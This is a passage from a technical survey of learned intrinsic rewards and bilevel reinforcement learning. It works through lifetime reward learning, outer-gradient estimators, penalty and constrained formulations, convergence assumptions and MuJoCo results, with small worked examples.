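The methods so far learn a reward while a single agent trains. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, return to the original definition and score a reward by everything an agent earns over a lifetime of many episodes. At the start of each lifetime they draw a new task and a new random policy, and only the reward function carries over. With $\tau$ for a task, $\theta_0$ for the initial policy and $T$ for the number of steps in a lifetime, the outer objective is

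$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r^E_t\Big]$$

The policy trains on the learned reward alone. The reward function is a recurrent network that processes the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes, so it can reward the agent for visiting a room the first time and stop once the agent has seen what is there. Differentiating through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues differentiate through only a few and train a second network to predict the task reward remaining in the agent's lifetime.

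In one grid world, an invisible goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep going back there. A count bonus and a curiosity bonus kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward acquired this pattern through training over many lifetimes, without a built-in novelty bonus. Each lifetime had only one goal, so there was no benefit in exploring further after finding it.

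In another grid world, object A was worth between -1 and 1, C between 0 and 0.5, and B never more than 0. The learned reward led agents to try A and C, avoid B, and settle on whichever of A and C was better. When the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the learned reward became negative for the agent's usual choice a few episodes before the swap. The agent became less committed to that choice and adapted faster. Someone looking only at the rewards from those episodes would conclude that they opposed the task, because they penalized the choice that still earned the most.

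These agents learned faster than agents trained on the task reward, with or without a count bonus. But the learned reward was trained over many earlier lifetimes, an advantage the other methods lacked. A fairer comparison is with methods that also learn across lifetimes but pass on a policy instead of a reward. One of these, RL², did better than the learned reward in the original setting, since its agents could already move around.

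The ranking reversed when Zheng and colleagues changed the agent's controls. After they swapped left with right and up with down, both policy-transfer methods they tested did poorly, but new agents trained with the learned reward still did well. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for Q-learning agents even though it had been learned with a different algorithm. The learned reward depends on changes in the state, not on particular actions, so it doesn't matter which button moves the agent left.

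### What the outer objective selects for

Such transfer is possible, but the outer objective doesn't require it. In all these methods, an auxiliary reward is aligned if it leads to high task return for the learner that the outer objective evaluates. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in this learner get the same score, even if they would produce opposite behaviours in another learner.

Suppose BARFI has learned a discount of 0 in the two-way choice, and its learned reward adds 0.5 to the task reward for entering path A and 0.2 for each step in room B. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.2 and takes path A, for a task return of 0.9. Removing the reward in room B wouldn't raise this return, so the outer gradient doesn't change it. With the same reward, an agent with a discount of 0.9 would value path A at $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$ and room B at 2, so it would go to room B and earn no task reward.

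Training for longer can expose the same problem. In the earlier choice between path A, room B and a dead end, with $c = 0.1$, the task return rose from 0.3 to about 0.43 and then fell to 0. An outer score measured at the peak would show a gain from training on that reward, but a longer run would erase it.

A learned reward can encourage wasted effort when the environment changes. The reward that Singh and colleagues found favors drinking because thirst stops the agent from eating. It would still encourage drinking in a world where thirsty agents could eat. A learned reward transferred better in a small test by Sorg and colleagues, where the best reward for the dark room yielded 0.0782 worms per step in the windy world, compared with 0.0806 for that world's own best reward. However, the test used the same agent in two worlds with similar layouts, and in both, the best plan was to go around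 a place that the agent's model represented incorrectly.

Gupta and colleagues give another reason to expect a learned reward to work less well with a new learning algorithm. They prove that a suitable learned reward can cancel certain errors in the learning algorithm, such as the bias in the usual policy gradient from dropping part of the discounting. This helps the algorithm that has the error, but the same reward would add an unnecessary correction to an algorithm without it.

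While the auxiliary reward is still being learned, a drop in task return provides a signal to change it, as long as the agent keeps visiting states that give task reward. A designer who freezes the learned reward and gives it to a new agent loses that feedback. The frozen reward is then an ordinary auxiliary reward with no guarantee of policy invariance, and its values may be much harder to interpret than those of a hand-written one.

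## Computing the outer gradient and reading the convergence theorems

LIRPG and BARFI both adjust a learned reward by following the outer gradient, the derivative of the task return with respect to the reward's parameters $\eta$. With the fully trained policy $\theta^*(\eta)$ in place of LIRPG's single update, the chain rule becomes

$$\nabla_\eta J_E = \frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta}\,\nabla_\theta J_E(\theta^*)$$

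The left-hand factor is the hard one to compute, because it describes how the result of an entire training run would change if the reward changed slightly. Retraining the agent once for every reward parameter would measure this, but would take far too much computation. Practical methods need less, but each introduces some bias or relies on an assumption about the inner problem.

### Softening the inner problem

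When the inner optimum is exact, a gradient method cannot use the task return to choose between path A and room B, because the return has zero gradient on both sides of its jump at $c = 0.09$.

Most convergence theorems therefore change the inner problem. They give the agent an extra reward for acting unpredictably, equal to a temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy then becomes a softmax, or Boltzmann, policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. With $q$ for the probability of path A, the example becomes

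$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{(10c-0.9)/\tau}}, \qquad \frac{dJ_E}{dc} = -\frac{9}{\tau}\,q(1-q)$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the agent takes path A about 10% of the time and the slope is about -1.6, so a gradient method would correctly lower the bonus. The result depends heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature | Probability of A at $c=0.2$ | Slope at $c=0.2$ | Slope at $c=0.09$ | Task return with no bonus |
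|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | -1.69 | -2.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 10% | -1.62 | -4.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | -0.18 | -11.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | -0.0015 | -22.5 | 0.90 |
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.90 |

The last column shows the bias that softening introduces. At a temperature of 0.5, even an agent with no bonus goes to room B about 14% of the time. Softening also changes which bonus is best. In the exact problem, every $c$ below 0.09 is equally good, but in the softened one a lower $c$ always helps, and the agent takes path A 99% of the time only once $c$ falls to about -0.14. Lowering the temperature removes this bias but makes the slope at $c = 0.2$ too flat to be useful.

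At $c = 0.09$ the two options tie, and the task return depends on how the problem's definition breaks the tie. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) lets the outer level choose among tied policies, which gives path A and a task return of 0.9. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the tied policy with the most entropy, where each state's entropy is weighted by how often the agent visits that state. The paper proves that this policy is unique and that the softened optimum approaches it as the temperature falls. In the example, this policy takes each option half the time, for a task return of 0.45.

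### Differentiating through a few updates

LIRPG treats the policy after one update as if it were the final trained policy. The same idea extends to $K$ updates if we record each inner-learner step and apply the chain rule back through all of them.

In the example, differentiating through a short training run captures only part of the gradient. The agent starts by choosing evenly, with $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a temperature of 0.5, a bonus of 0.2 and a step size of 1. Differentiating through one update gives a slope of -0.55, and through five updates -1.45, compared with -1.62 for the fully trained policy. The one-update slope is exact for an agent that has had one update, and is biased only as an estimate for an agent that will keep training.

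The computation grows with the number of updates, so Zheng and colleagues differentiated through only a few when they learned rewards over whole lifetimes. Shen and colleagues also point out that the existing theory for this approach assumes a strongly convex inner problem, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but a policy's return doesn't have that shape.

### Implicit differentiation

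BARFI avoids the record of past updates by using a property of the end point. At an inner optimum the inner gradient is zero, and it must stay zero when $\eta$ changes a little and the policy adjusts. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\eta}J$$

where $J$ is the inner objective. The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the inner objective with respect to every pair of policy parameters.

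At a temperature of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.2, the inner optimum is $\theta^* = -2.2$. The second derivative there is -0.045 and the mixed derivative is -0.90, so $d\theta^*/dc = -20$. Multiplying this by the task's policy gradient, 0.081, gives the correct slope of -1.62, regardless of how the agent reached the optimum.

The inverse Hessian is hard to compute. A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the agent has to estimate them from sampled episodes. Low temperatures make the result even less accurate. At $\tau = 0.1$ the second derivative in the example is about -0.0000017, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the mixed derivative roughly 600,000 times. At $\tau = 0$ the best $\theta$ is minus infinity, so the formula is undefined.

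### PARL and the data that the policy generates

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) applies implicit differentiation to rewards learned from people's preferences. The outer level fits a reward to comparisons between pairs of the agent's episodes, and the inner level trains a policy on that reward. Changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the episodes the outer level uses. The usual procedure omits this dependence by treating the compared episodes as fixed data.

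Let $U_\eta(d)$ be the outer score of an episode $d$. The full gradient of its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U_\eta(d)\sum_{h}\nabla_\eta\log\pi_{\theta^*(\eta)}(a_h\mid s_h)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta U_\eta(d)\big]$$

The usual procedure keeps only the second term. When the outer score is the task return, the gradient it computes is zero, because the task return of a given episode doesn't depend on the auxiliary reward. In the example, an episode on path A has a task return of 0.9 whatever the bonus. The bonus affects the expected task return only by changing how often the agent takes that path, and the first term measures this effect.

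Chakraborty and colleagues approximate the inner optimum with $K$ policy-gradient steps, then use the Hessian formula. They tested the method on a simulated walking robot and two robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. The method approached the performance of an agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing preference-based methods.

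### Using the softmax formula directly

Softening the inner problem has another advantage. The best policy now has an explicit formula, so the derivative can come from the formula instead of from a Hessian. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, differentiate the softmax and obtain

$$\nabla_\eta\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{\tau}\big[\nabla_\eta Q^*(s,a) - \nabla_\eta V^*(s)\big]$$

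$$\nabla_\eta Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The second line is an ordinary value function with the reward replaced by its derivative. An agent can estimate it by acting and summing the derivatives along the way.

In the example, raising $c$ increases the value of room B at a rate of 10 and leaves the value of path A unchanged. Since the agent goes to room B 90% of the time, the value of the starting state rises at a rate of 9. The logarithm of the probability of path A therefore changes at a rate of $(0-9)/0.5 = -18$. Multiplying this rate by the path's probability of 0.1 and its task return of 0.9 gives -1.62 again.

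This works without convexity because the Bellman equation, with the entropy term included, makes the optimal value function the fixed point of a contraction, a map that shrinks distances by the discount factor $\gamma$. The matrix to invert is $I - \gamma P$, where $P$ holds the state-to-state probabilities under the optimal policy, and it has an inverse whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

The formula is exact only for the exact softmax optimum, and the factor $1/\tau$ magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in the bracket becomes 0.2 at a temperature of 0.5 and 2 at a temperature of 0.05. The sampled-data version also assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

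### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the trained policy altogether. They treat the reward parameters and the policy as variables of a single problem, and subtract a penalty for any policy that falls short of the inner optimum:

$$\max_{\eta,\pi}\ J_E(\pi) - \kappa\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_{E+I}(\pi';\eta) - J_{E+I}(\pi;\eta)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the optimality gap, which is zero when $\pi$ is optimal for the inner problem. Its derivative with respect to $\eta$ is the discounted sum of reward derivatives under the best inner policy minus the same sum under $\pi$. The method needs no second derivatives, but it has to solve the inner problem approximately at every step.

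The penalty weight $\kappa$ has to be large. In the unsoftened example at $c = 0.2$, the gap is $1.1q$ and the task return is $0.9q$. If $\kappa$ is below about 0.82, the solution pairs this bonus with path A, even though an agent trained with the bonus would never learn to take that path. A large weight prevents this. The gradient with respect to $c$ is then $-10\kappa q$, which lowers the bonus as long as the policy variable gives path A some probability. If $q$ reaches zero first, the gradient vanishes and the search is stuck in room B.

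The paper shows that if the outer score never exceeds $C/2$ in size, a weight of at least $C/\delta$ ensures that a global solution has a gap of at most $\delta$. In the example $C$ is 1.8, so a gap of at most 0.01 needs a weight of 180. But a small gap in the mixed return doesn't guarantee a small error in the task return. At $c = 0.091$, room B has a mixed return of 0.91 and path A has 0.90, so path A is within the tolerance. A solution to the penalised problem can therefore have a task return of 0.9, even though a fully trained agent with this bonus would choose room B and get a task return of 0.

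Softening fixes this weakness. For a second penalty, based on the Bellman equation, Shen and colleagues prove that a gap of $\epsilon$ changes the best outer score by at most $L\sqrt{\epsilon/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $L$ limits how fast the outer score changes with the policy. The bound becomes useless as $\tau$ approaches zero, which is when near-ties matter most.

Zeng and colleagues turn the penalty into an estimate of the outer gradient itself. They train two policies side by side. One, $\pi^*$, maximises the softened mixed objective $J$. The other, $\pi_w$, maximises the same objective plus a small weight $w = 1/\kappa$ on the outer score. When the outer score is the task return, the estimate is

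$$\nabla_\eta J_E \approx \frac{1}{w}\Big[\nabla_\eta J(\pi_w;\eta) - \nabla_\eta J(\pi^*;\eta)\Big]$$

The second agent gives the task reward slightly more weight, and the estimate comes from how much less it uses the auxiliary reward. At a temperature of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.2, a weight of $w = 0.1$ raises the probability of path A from 9.98% to 11.71%, and the formula gives -1.74. A weight of 0.01 gives -1.63, much closer to the true value of -1.62. The bias shrinks in proportion to $w$, but the noise grows because the formula divides a small difference by a small number. With $w = 0.01$, an error of one percentage point in either probability shifts the estimate by 10.

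Earlier penalty methods finish training the inner policies before each change to the reward. This algorithm updates the value estimates, policies and reward in a single loop, using one step of experience from each policy. The value estimates have the largest step size, the policies a smaller one and the reward the smallest, so that the value estimates and policies can adjust as the reward changes. The penalty weight rises and the temperature falls on a schedule.

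### What the theorems assume and conclude

Several of the theorems rely on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires a fixed $\mu > 0$ such that

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2 \ge \mu\,\big(\max J - J\big)$$

Under this condition, a small gradient means that the policy is nearly optimal. In the table, $K$ is the number of outer updates.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
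| Chakraborty and colleagues | PL condition with a unique inner optimum; Hessian eigenvalues kept away from zero; exact derivatives | Average squared outer gradient falls as $1/K$ |
| Yang and colleagues | Finite states and actions; fixed positive temperature; smooth, bounded rewards | Falls as $1/K$, down to a floor set by the inner policy's error |
| Shen and colleagues | Finite states and actions; positive temperature; every state reachable under every policy; accurate inner solutions | Squared gradient of the penalised objective falls as $\kappa/K$, down to a floor |
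| Zeng and colleagues, fixed temperature | Softmax table; every state a possible start; invertible Hessian; a PL-type condition | Smallest expected squared gradient so far falls as $K^{-1/3}$, for the softened problem |
| Zeng and colleagues, falling temperature | The same | Falls as $K^{-1/10}$, for the original problem |

These conclusions all concern stationary points, where the gradient is zero, rather than the best possible auxiliary reward. Stationary points include local optima and flat regions. In the original A-or-B problem, $c = 0.2$ is a stationary point with a task return of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the squared slope there is about 0.000002, so a designer who starts at that point and stops when the squared slope is below 0.00001 would stop immediately.

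The same holds in any finite problem where one policy is strictly best under the mixed reward. A small enough change to the reward leaves that policy best, so if the outer score is the task return, its gradient is zero. Almost any auxiliary reward can therefore be a stationary point of the unsoftened problem, including one that leads the agent away from the task. This means that Zeng and colleagues' result for the original problem guarantees very little for learned auxiliary rewards, even though it looks like the most useful result in the table. Any benefit from the algorithm must come while the temperature is still high enough to give a usable gradient.

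The theorem's schedule is also very slow. The temperature falls as $k^{-1/20}$ after $k$ iterations, so halving it takes about a million iterations and a tenfold reduction takes $10^{20}$. Cutting the bound on the squared gradient tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times as many iterations, compared with 1,000 times at a fixed temperature. These are worst-case rates, and the method did better in experiments. In one on a 10-by-10 grid, the outer variable set the position of a goal that an agent moved toward. The outer score combined the goal's distance from the centre with a preference for moves down and to the right. Letting the temperature fall gave a better outer score than either of two fixed temperatures. A method that ignored the policy's response to the reward got stuck at a worse solution.

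The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. Suppose the unsoftened agent at $c = 0.2$ takes path A 99.9% of the time. Its return is 1.1 short of the best mixed return, but the squared gradient is only about 0.000001. As the agent becomes more certain, both the gradient and any $\mu$ that could satisfy the PL condition approach zero. Shen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both object that no one has established a PL condition with a single constant for reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues note that it can hold for a softened table if every action keeps some minimum probability.

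Their assumption that the Hessian is invertible also fails for a softmax table, which stores a score for each action. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the return is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. Fixing one score per state removes this flat direction, but the assumption also covers a temperature of zero, where the second derivative in the example is zero when the agent chooses A and B equally often.

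For exploration bonuses, the condition on starting states matters most. The results of Shen and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues assume that an episode can begin in any state, but an agent that sometimes starts next to the last door in *Montezuma's Revenge* hardly needs a bonus to reach it. Both results also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy, which rules out a room B with no exit. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), which extends this work to problems with constraints, notes that most analyses still need smoothness, convexity or similarly strong conditions on the inner problem.

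### Policies that are neural networks

A neural network of limited size may not be able to represent every softmax policy, as a table can. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the softmax formula to this case and to continuous states and actions. It replaces the derivatives of the value functions with surrogates that add up reward derivatives under the ideal softmax policy. The error in the outer gradient is then at most proportional to two quantities: how far the network's best policy is from the softmax policy it implies, and how differently the two policies respond to a change in the reward.

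The paper reports that the number of samples needed to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\epsilon^{-3}$ for the best earlier method. Unlike that method, it does not require the outer objective to satisfy a PL condition. If the inner problem has several optima, the analysis follows one of them. More data reduces the sampling error but not the error from the network's limited capacity.

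That second error can be large. Suppose the network in the A-or-B example can't make the probability of path A lower than 20%. At a temperature of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.2, its best policy is at this limit, and a small change in the bonus doesn't move it, so the true slope is zero. The surrogate formula uses the response of the ideal softmax policy instead and gives about -3.2. This is consistent with the theorem, whose error bound is large here because the two policies respond very differently to the bonus. The wrong slope happens to point in a useful direction in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

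Experiments with networks therefore test the algorithms outside the tabular theory. Yang and colleagues trained agents on preferences in three Atari games and three simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. In *BeamRider*, their method averaged 8,460, compared with 6,125 for the usual procedure, which alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy. An agent trained on the true score reached 9,780.

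However, the learned reward predicted only about 54% of the preferences correctly, compared with about 85% under the usual procedure. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the part of the outer gradient that passes through the policy, which they think favours rewards that help the agent explore. They may be right, but predicting preferences was the outer objective, and 54% is barely better than guessing. Although the higher score is evidence that the learned reward was useful for training, it is poor evidence that the algorithm solved the bilevel problem.

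### When the inner reward is only an estimate

All of these methods assume that the outer level knows the reward the inner agent is maximising. A designer who wrote that reward knows it, but someone shaping the environment of a human driver or another company's robot would have to infer it from behaviour. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) shows that when the reward is inferred, potential-based shaping, which is harmless to an ordinary agent, can corrupt the outer gradient.

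Behaviour in one environment can't distinguish a reward from the same reward plus a shaping term, because both have the same optimal policy. In their setting, the outer variable $x$ changes the transition probabilities and not the reward. The outer gradient then depends on

$$\nabla_x Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,V(s_{t+1})\,\nabla_x\log p_x(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

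where $V$ and $Q$ are the inner agent's own values. An unnoticed potential $\Phi$ in the estimated reward replaces $V$ with $V - \Phi$, and the error no longer cancels.

Suppose a door leads to a prize worth 1 with probability $x$, and otherwise to an empty room worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the door is worth $0.9x$, so its value rises with $x$ at a rate of 0.9. If the estimated reward contains a potential of 2 at the prize, the estimated value of arriving there is $1 - 2 = -1$, and the calculated rate for the door is -0.9. The designer would conclude that making the prize more likely makes the door less attractive to the agent. At the original $x$, the estimate still predicts behaviour correctly, because the reward for choosing the door contains a compensating $1.8x$. But the estimate stores that amount as a fixed number, so it is wrong when $x$ changes.

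The problem doesn't arise when the outer variable changes only the reward, as in LIRPG and BARFI. The softmax formula then uses derivatives of the reward, and any potential function shifts $\nabla_\eta Q^*$ and $\nabla_\eta V^*$ by the same amount, so the potential cancels in their difference.

Kusaka and colleagues' remedy relies on each outer update changing the environment. A shaping term that fits the agent's behaviour under one set of transition probabilities usually won't fit under another, so combining the estimates from different environments narrows down the true reward. They prove that this recovers the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the inner agent always responds optimally, and that the environments differ enough to identify every weight.

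Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated building with eight zones, where the outer level chose insulation and airflow and the inner agent controlled the heating and cooling. Over five runs, estimating the reward only once gave gradients as large as $10^7$ and poor results. Combining several estimates kept the gradients near 10 and earned a higher outer return than a comparison method that knew the true reward and computed the exact gradient. They attribute the higher return to the estimated reward being smoother, not to a more accurate gradient. The true reward had steep slopes that trapped the exact method in a poor local optimum.

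## Adding explicit constraints to the bilevel problem

In the bilevel problems so far, the inner agent was free to do whatever earned the most mixed reward. Often it also has to respect a limit, such as a robot's energy budget, a cap on time spent near people or a minimum task return. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $g(s,a)$ for each step and a budget $d$ for the expected discounted total:

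$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Setting the cost to $-r^E$ and the budget to $-m$ turns this into a minimum task return of $m$. EIPO and HEPO impose constraints of that kind while leaving the auxiliary reward fixed. If the outer level also chooses the reward parameters $\eta$, the full problem is

$$\max_{\eta}\ J_E(\pi_\eta) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\eta \in \arg\max_\pi\big\{J_{E+I}(\pi;\eta)\ :\ J_C(\pi)\le d\big\}$$

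A designer can also restrict the reward parameters, for instance by requiring the bonus in room B to stay below 0.08. This is easy to enforce because a program can check the number without running the agent. But the right cap is usually unknown, and capping the reward doesn't guarantee any limit on the agent's behavior. A limit on the inner policy applies whatever the size of the bonus, but checking it requires estimating the limited quantity from episodes for every reward the outer level tries.

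### How the inner solution jumps

Suppose entering room B has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.5, so the agent may enter it at most half the time. The minimum task return of 0.45 in the earlier multiplier example imposes the same limit. The table shows the constrained solution for an exact agent and for one softened with an entropy reward at a temperature of 0.5. The multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost that would make the agent respect the budget, and the slope refers to the softened agent's task return.

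| Bonus $c$ | Exact agent: probability of B | Softened agent: probability of B | Multiplier | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 31% | 0 | -3.85 |
| 0.09 | anything from 0 to 50% | 50% | 0 | -4.5 from below, 0 from above |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 1.1 | 0 |

The exact agent's behaviour jumps from 0 to 50% as the constraint starts to bind. Softening removes the jump but leaves a kink, where the task return has a different slope on each side.

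Ordinary implicit differentiation relies on the inner gradient being zero at the optimum. At $c = 0.2$ it isn't zero, because the agent would gain by entering room B more often and only the budget stops it. We can instead differentiate a larger set of equations that includes the multiplier, but which equations apply depends on whether the constraint binds. At $c = 0.09$, one set gives a derivative of -4.5 and the other gives 0. *An Augmented Lagrangian Value Function Method for Lower-level Constrained Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Nie, Li and Wen, 2025) identifies this possible loss of differentiability as the key issue for implicit-gradient methods with inner constraints.

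A worse jump can occur when the outer level adjusts the cost. Let the budget be 0, the bonus 0.2 and the cost of entering room B a variable $y$. At $y = 0$ the exact agent always enters, and the task return is 0. At $y = 0.001$ the constraint forbids it from entering, and the task return is 0.9. With a budget of 0.01 the change is gradual, because the agent can enter with probability up to $0.01/y$ once $y$ exceeds 0.01. Path A now costs strictly less than the budget. The requirement that some policy do so is called Slater's condition, and most theory of Lagrange multipliers depends on it.

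### Scoring the policy that training returns

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* fixes a training algorithm for the inner agent and scores a reward by the expected outcome of one run of that algorithm, so it never needs the exact solution. Because training is random, this expectation can change smoothly with the reward even where the exact solution jumps.

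To get a gradient, the method replaces every reward the inner agent receives with a weighted coin flip. For a reward $a$ between $-A$ and $A$, the agent receives $2A$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{4A}$ and $-2A$ otherwise, which averages to $a$. If $A$ is 1, a bonus of 0.2 becomes +2 with probability 55% and -2 with probability 45%. Costs get the same treatment. The reward parameters now affect training only through the odds of the coins, and those odds have a simple derivative. When the outer score is the task return, the outer gradient is

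$$\nabla_\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_E(\pi_Z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(J_E(\pi_Z) - J_E(\pi_0)\big)\sum_j \nabla_\eta\log P_\eta(B_j)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi_Z$ is the policy that training run $Z$ returns, and $B_j$ is the result of the $j$th coin. If a run's final task return tends to be low when its coins for room B come up positive unusually often, the estimate lowers the bonus. The estimate works like an ordinary policy gradient, with a whole training run in place of an episode. The program doesn't have to differentiate through any inner update or invert a Hessian.

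The inner algorithm is a multiplier method that runs for $K$ rounds. In each round, it takes $N$ steps to estimate a natural gradient, which is a policy gradient rescaled by how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. It then updates the policy and raises or lowers the multiplier according to the measured cost. At the end, it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

The coins make the gradient estimate noisy. The coin for a bonus of 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 2, ten times the bonus, and the gradient sums a term for every coin in the run. To bring the inner error down to $\delta$, the algorithm needs about $\delta^{-2}$ rounds, or 10,000 for $\delta = 0.01$. If $\epsilon$ is the target for the squared outer gradient, the total number of environment steps grows as $\delta^{-6}\epsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of $\delta^{-2}$ comes from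 the length of each inner run. The other two arise because longer runs make the outer objective less smooth and its gradient estimate noisier. If $\delta = \epsilon$, the total grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving both tolerances takes 256 times as many steps.

The paper contributes a formulation, a gradient estimator and this bound, but no experimental comparison. It describes reward design as an application, in which the agent's reward is the task reward plus a learned term, the safety limit stays fixed, and the outer score is the task return minus a penalty on large reward parameters. As in the optimal reward problem, a learned term can help without changing the exact optimum, because the score depends on what a finite training run achieves.

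### Learning from a stalled agent's mistakes

*UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) starts with an agent that has trained on the task reward and stopped improving. It uses the agent's behaviour to build a hint and a constraint.

For the hint, they apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward $\hat r$ that would make the observed behaviour optimal. The difference between the task reward and $\hat r$ indicates what the agent has in effect misunderstood. The outer level then learns a weight $\theta(s,a)$ on this difference:

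$$r_\theta(s,a) = r^E(s,a) + \theta(s,a)\,\big[r^E(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big]$$

Liu and Zhu found this worked much better than learning a reward network from scratch, which requires searching a far larger space. As with Hu and colleagues' weighted hints, the weight has no effect where the quantity it multiplies is zero.

For the constraint, they look for the agent's worst mistakes. If $\pi_A$ is the stalled policy, the "misleading level" of an action is

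$$l(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q_E^{\pi_A}(s,a') - Q_E^{\pi_A}(s,a)$$

The misleading level of a state-action pair is the task return the agent loses by taking that action instead of the best available one and then continuing as usual. Choosing room B over path A, for example, has a misleading level of 0.9. The method assigns a cost to the state-action pairs with the highest levels and limits the total cost.

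Training uses three nested loops. The innermost loop finds a softmax policy for the shaped reward minus the multiplier times the cost. The middle loop adjusts the multiplier, and the outer loop adjusts $\theta$. The outer gradient accounts for how the multiplier changes when the reward changes. In the A-or-B example with a binding budget, raising the bonus by 0.01 raises the value of room B by 0.1, but it also raises the multiplier by 0.1. The two effects cancel, which gives the correct slope of zero.

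### What the global-optimality theorem requires

With suitable step sizes and smooth, bounded rewards, Liu and Zhu prove that the average squared outer gradient goes to zero as the numbers of outer and middle iterations grow. They also state a stronger result for finite states and actions, that the agent's task return converges to the highest value any policy can achieve. This would remove the stationary-point problem that limits other convergence theorems, but the proof depends on conditions that conflict with each other or with the constraint.

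The proof assumes that the agent's cost always exactly equals the budget, because it sets the gradient with respect to the multiplier to zero. If an agent would stay under budget anyway, the multiplier should stop at zero, but the algorithm as written doesn't keep it from going negative. For example, with a bonus of 0.05 and the method's temperature of 1, the softened agent enters room B 40% of the time, which is within the budget of 0.5. The multiplier would still fall to -0.4, which amounts to adding a reward of 0.4 for entering. The agent would then enter half the time, and its task return would drop from 0.54 to 0.45.

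A later step of the proof assumes instead that the agent avoids the costly pairs completely, but a softmax policy with a finite multiplier gives every action some probability. According to the same step, the shaped reward can be arbitrarily large, while the convergence result it builds on assumes a bounded reward. The step also treats a nonzero derivative of every Q-value with respect to $\theta$ as enough to rule out a bad stationary point. But a parameter that raises the values of A and B by the same amount has nonzero derivatives for both and doesn't affect the choice between them.

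The constraint can also exclude the best policy. Suppose path A leads to a junction where the stalled agent takes the correct turn only 10% of the time, and a third option immediately gives a task reward of 0.5. Path A is worth 0.09 to this agent, so stepping onto it has a misleading level of 0.41. The wrong turn at the junction has a level of 1. If the method penalises both actions and the budget is zero, the agent can get at most 0.5, although taking path A and turning correctly would give it 0.9. The theorem therefore needs at least one more condition, that some optimal policy satisfies the constraint. The misleading level can't be used to check this, because it is calculated from what the stalled agent would do next.

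### The MuJoCo results

The method still works well in practice. Liu and Zhu tested it on four simulated robots whose task reward was accumulated and delivered every 20 steps, as in the LIRPG experiments. The stalled agent was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that includes an entropy reward. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Robot | SAC | LIRPG | Constraint only | Shaping only | Both |
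|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 | 548 | 422 | 696 | 716 |
| Hopper | 193 | 247 | 210 | 289 | 318 |
| Walker2d | 135 | 205 | 176 | 211 | 243 |
| Ant | 68 | 78 | 75 | 88 | 106 |

The full method improved on SAC by 55% to 87%, and by 20% to 48% when the robots received their reward at every step. Most of the improvement came from the shaping. Adding the constraint to the shaping raised the return by 20% for Ant but by only 3% for HalfCheetah, which is well within the spread between runs.

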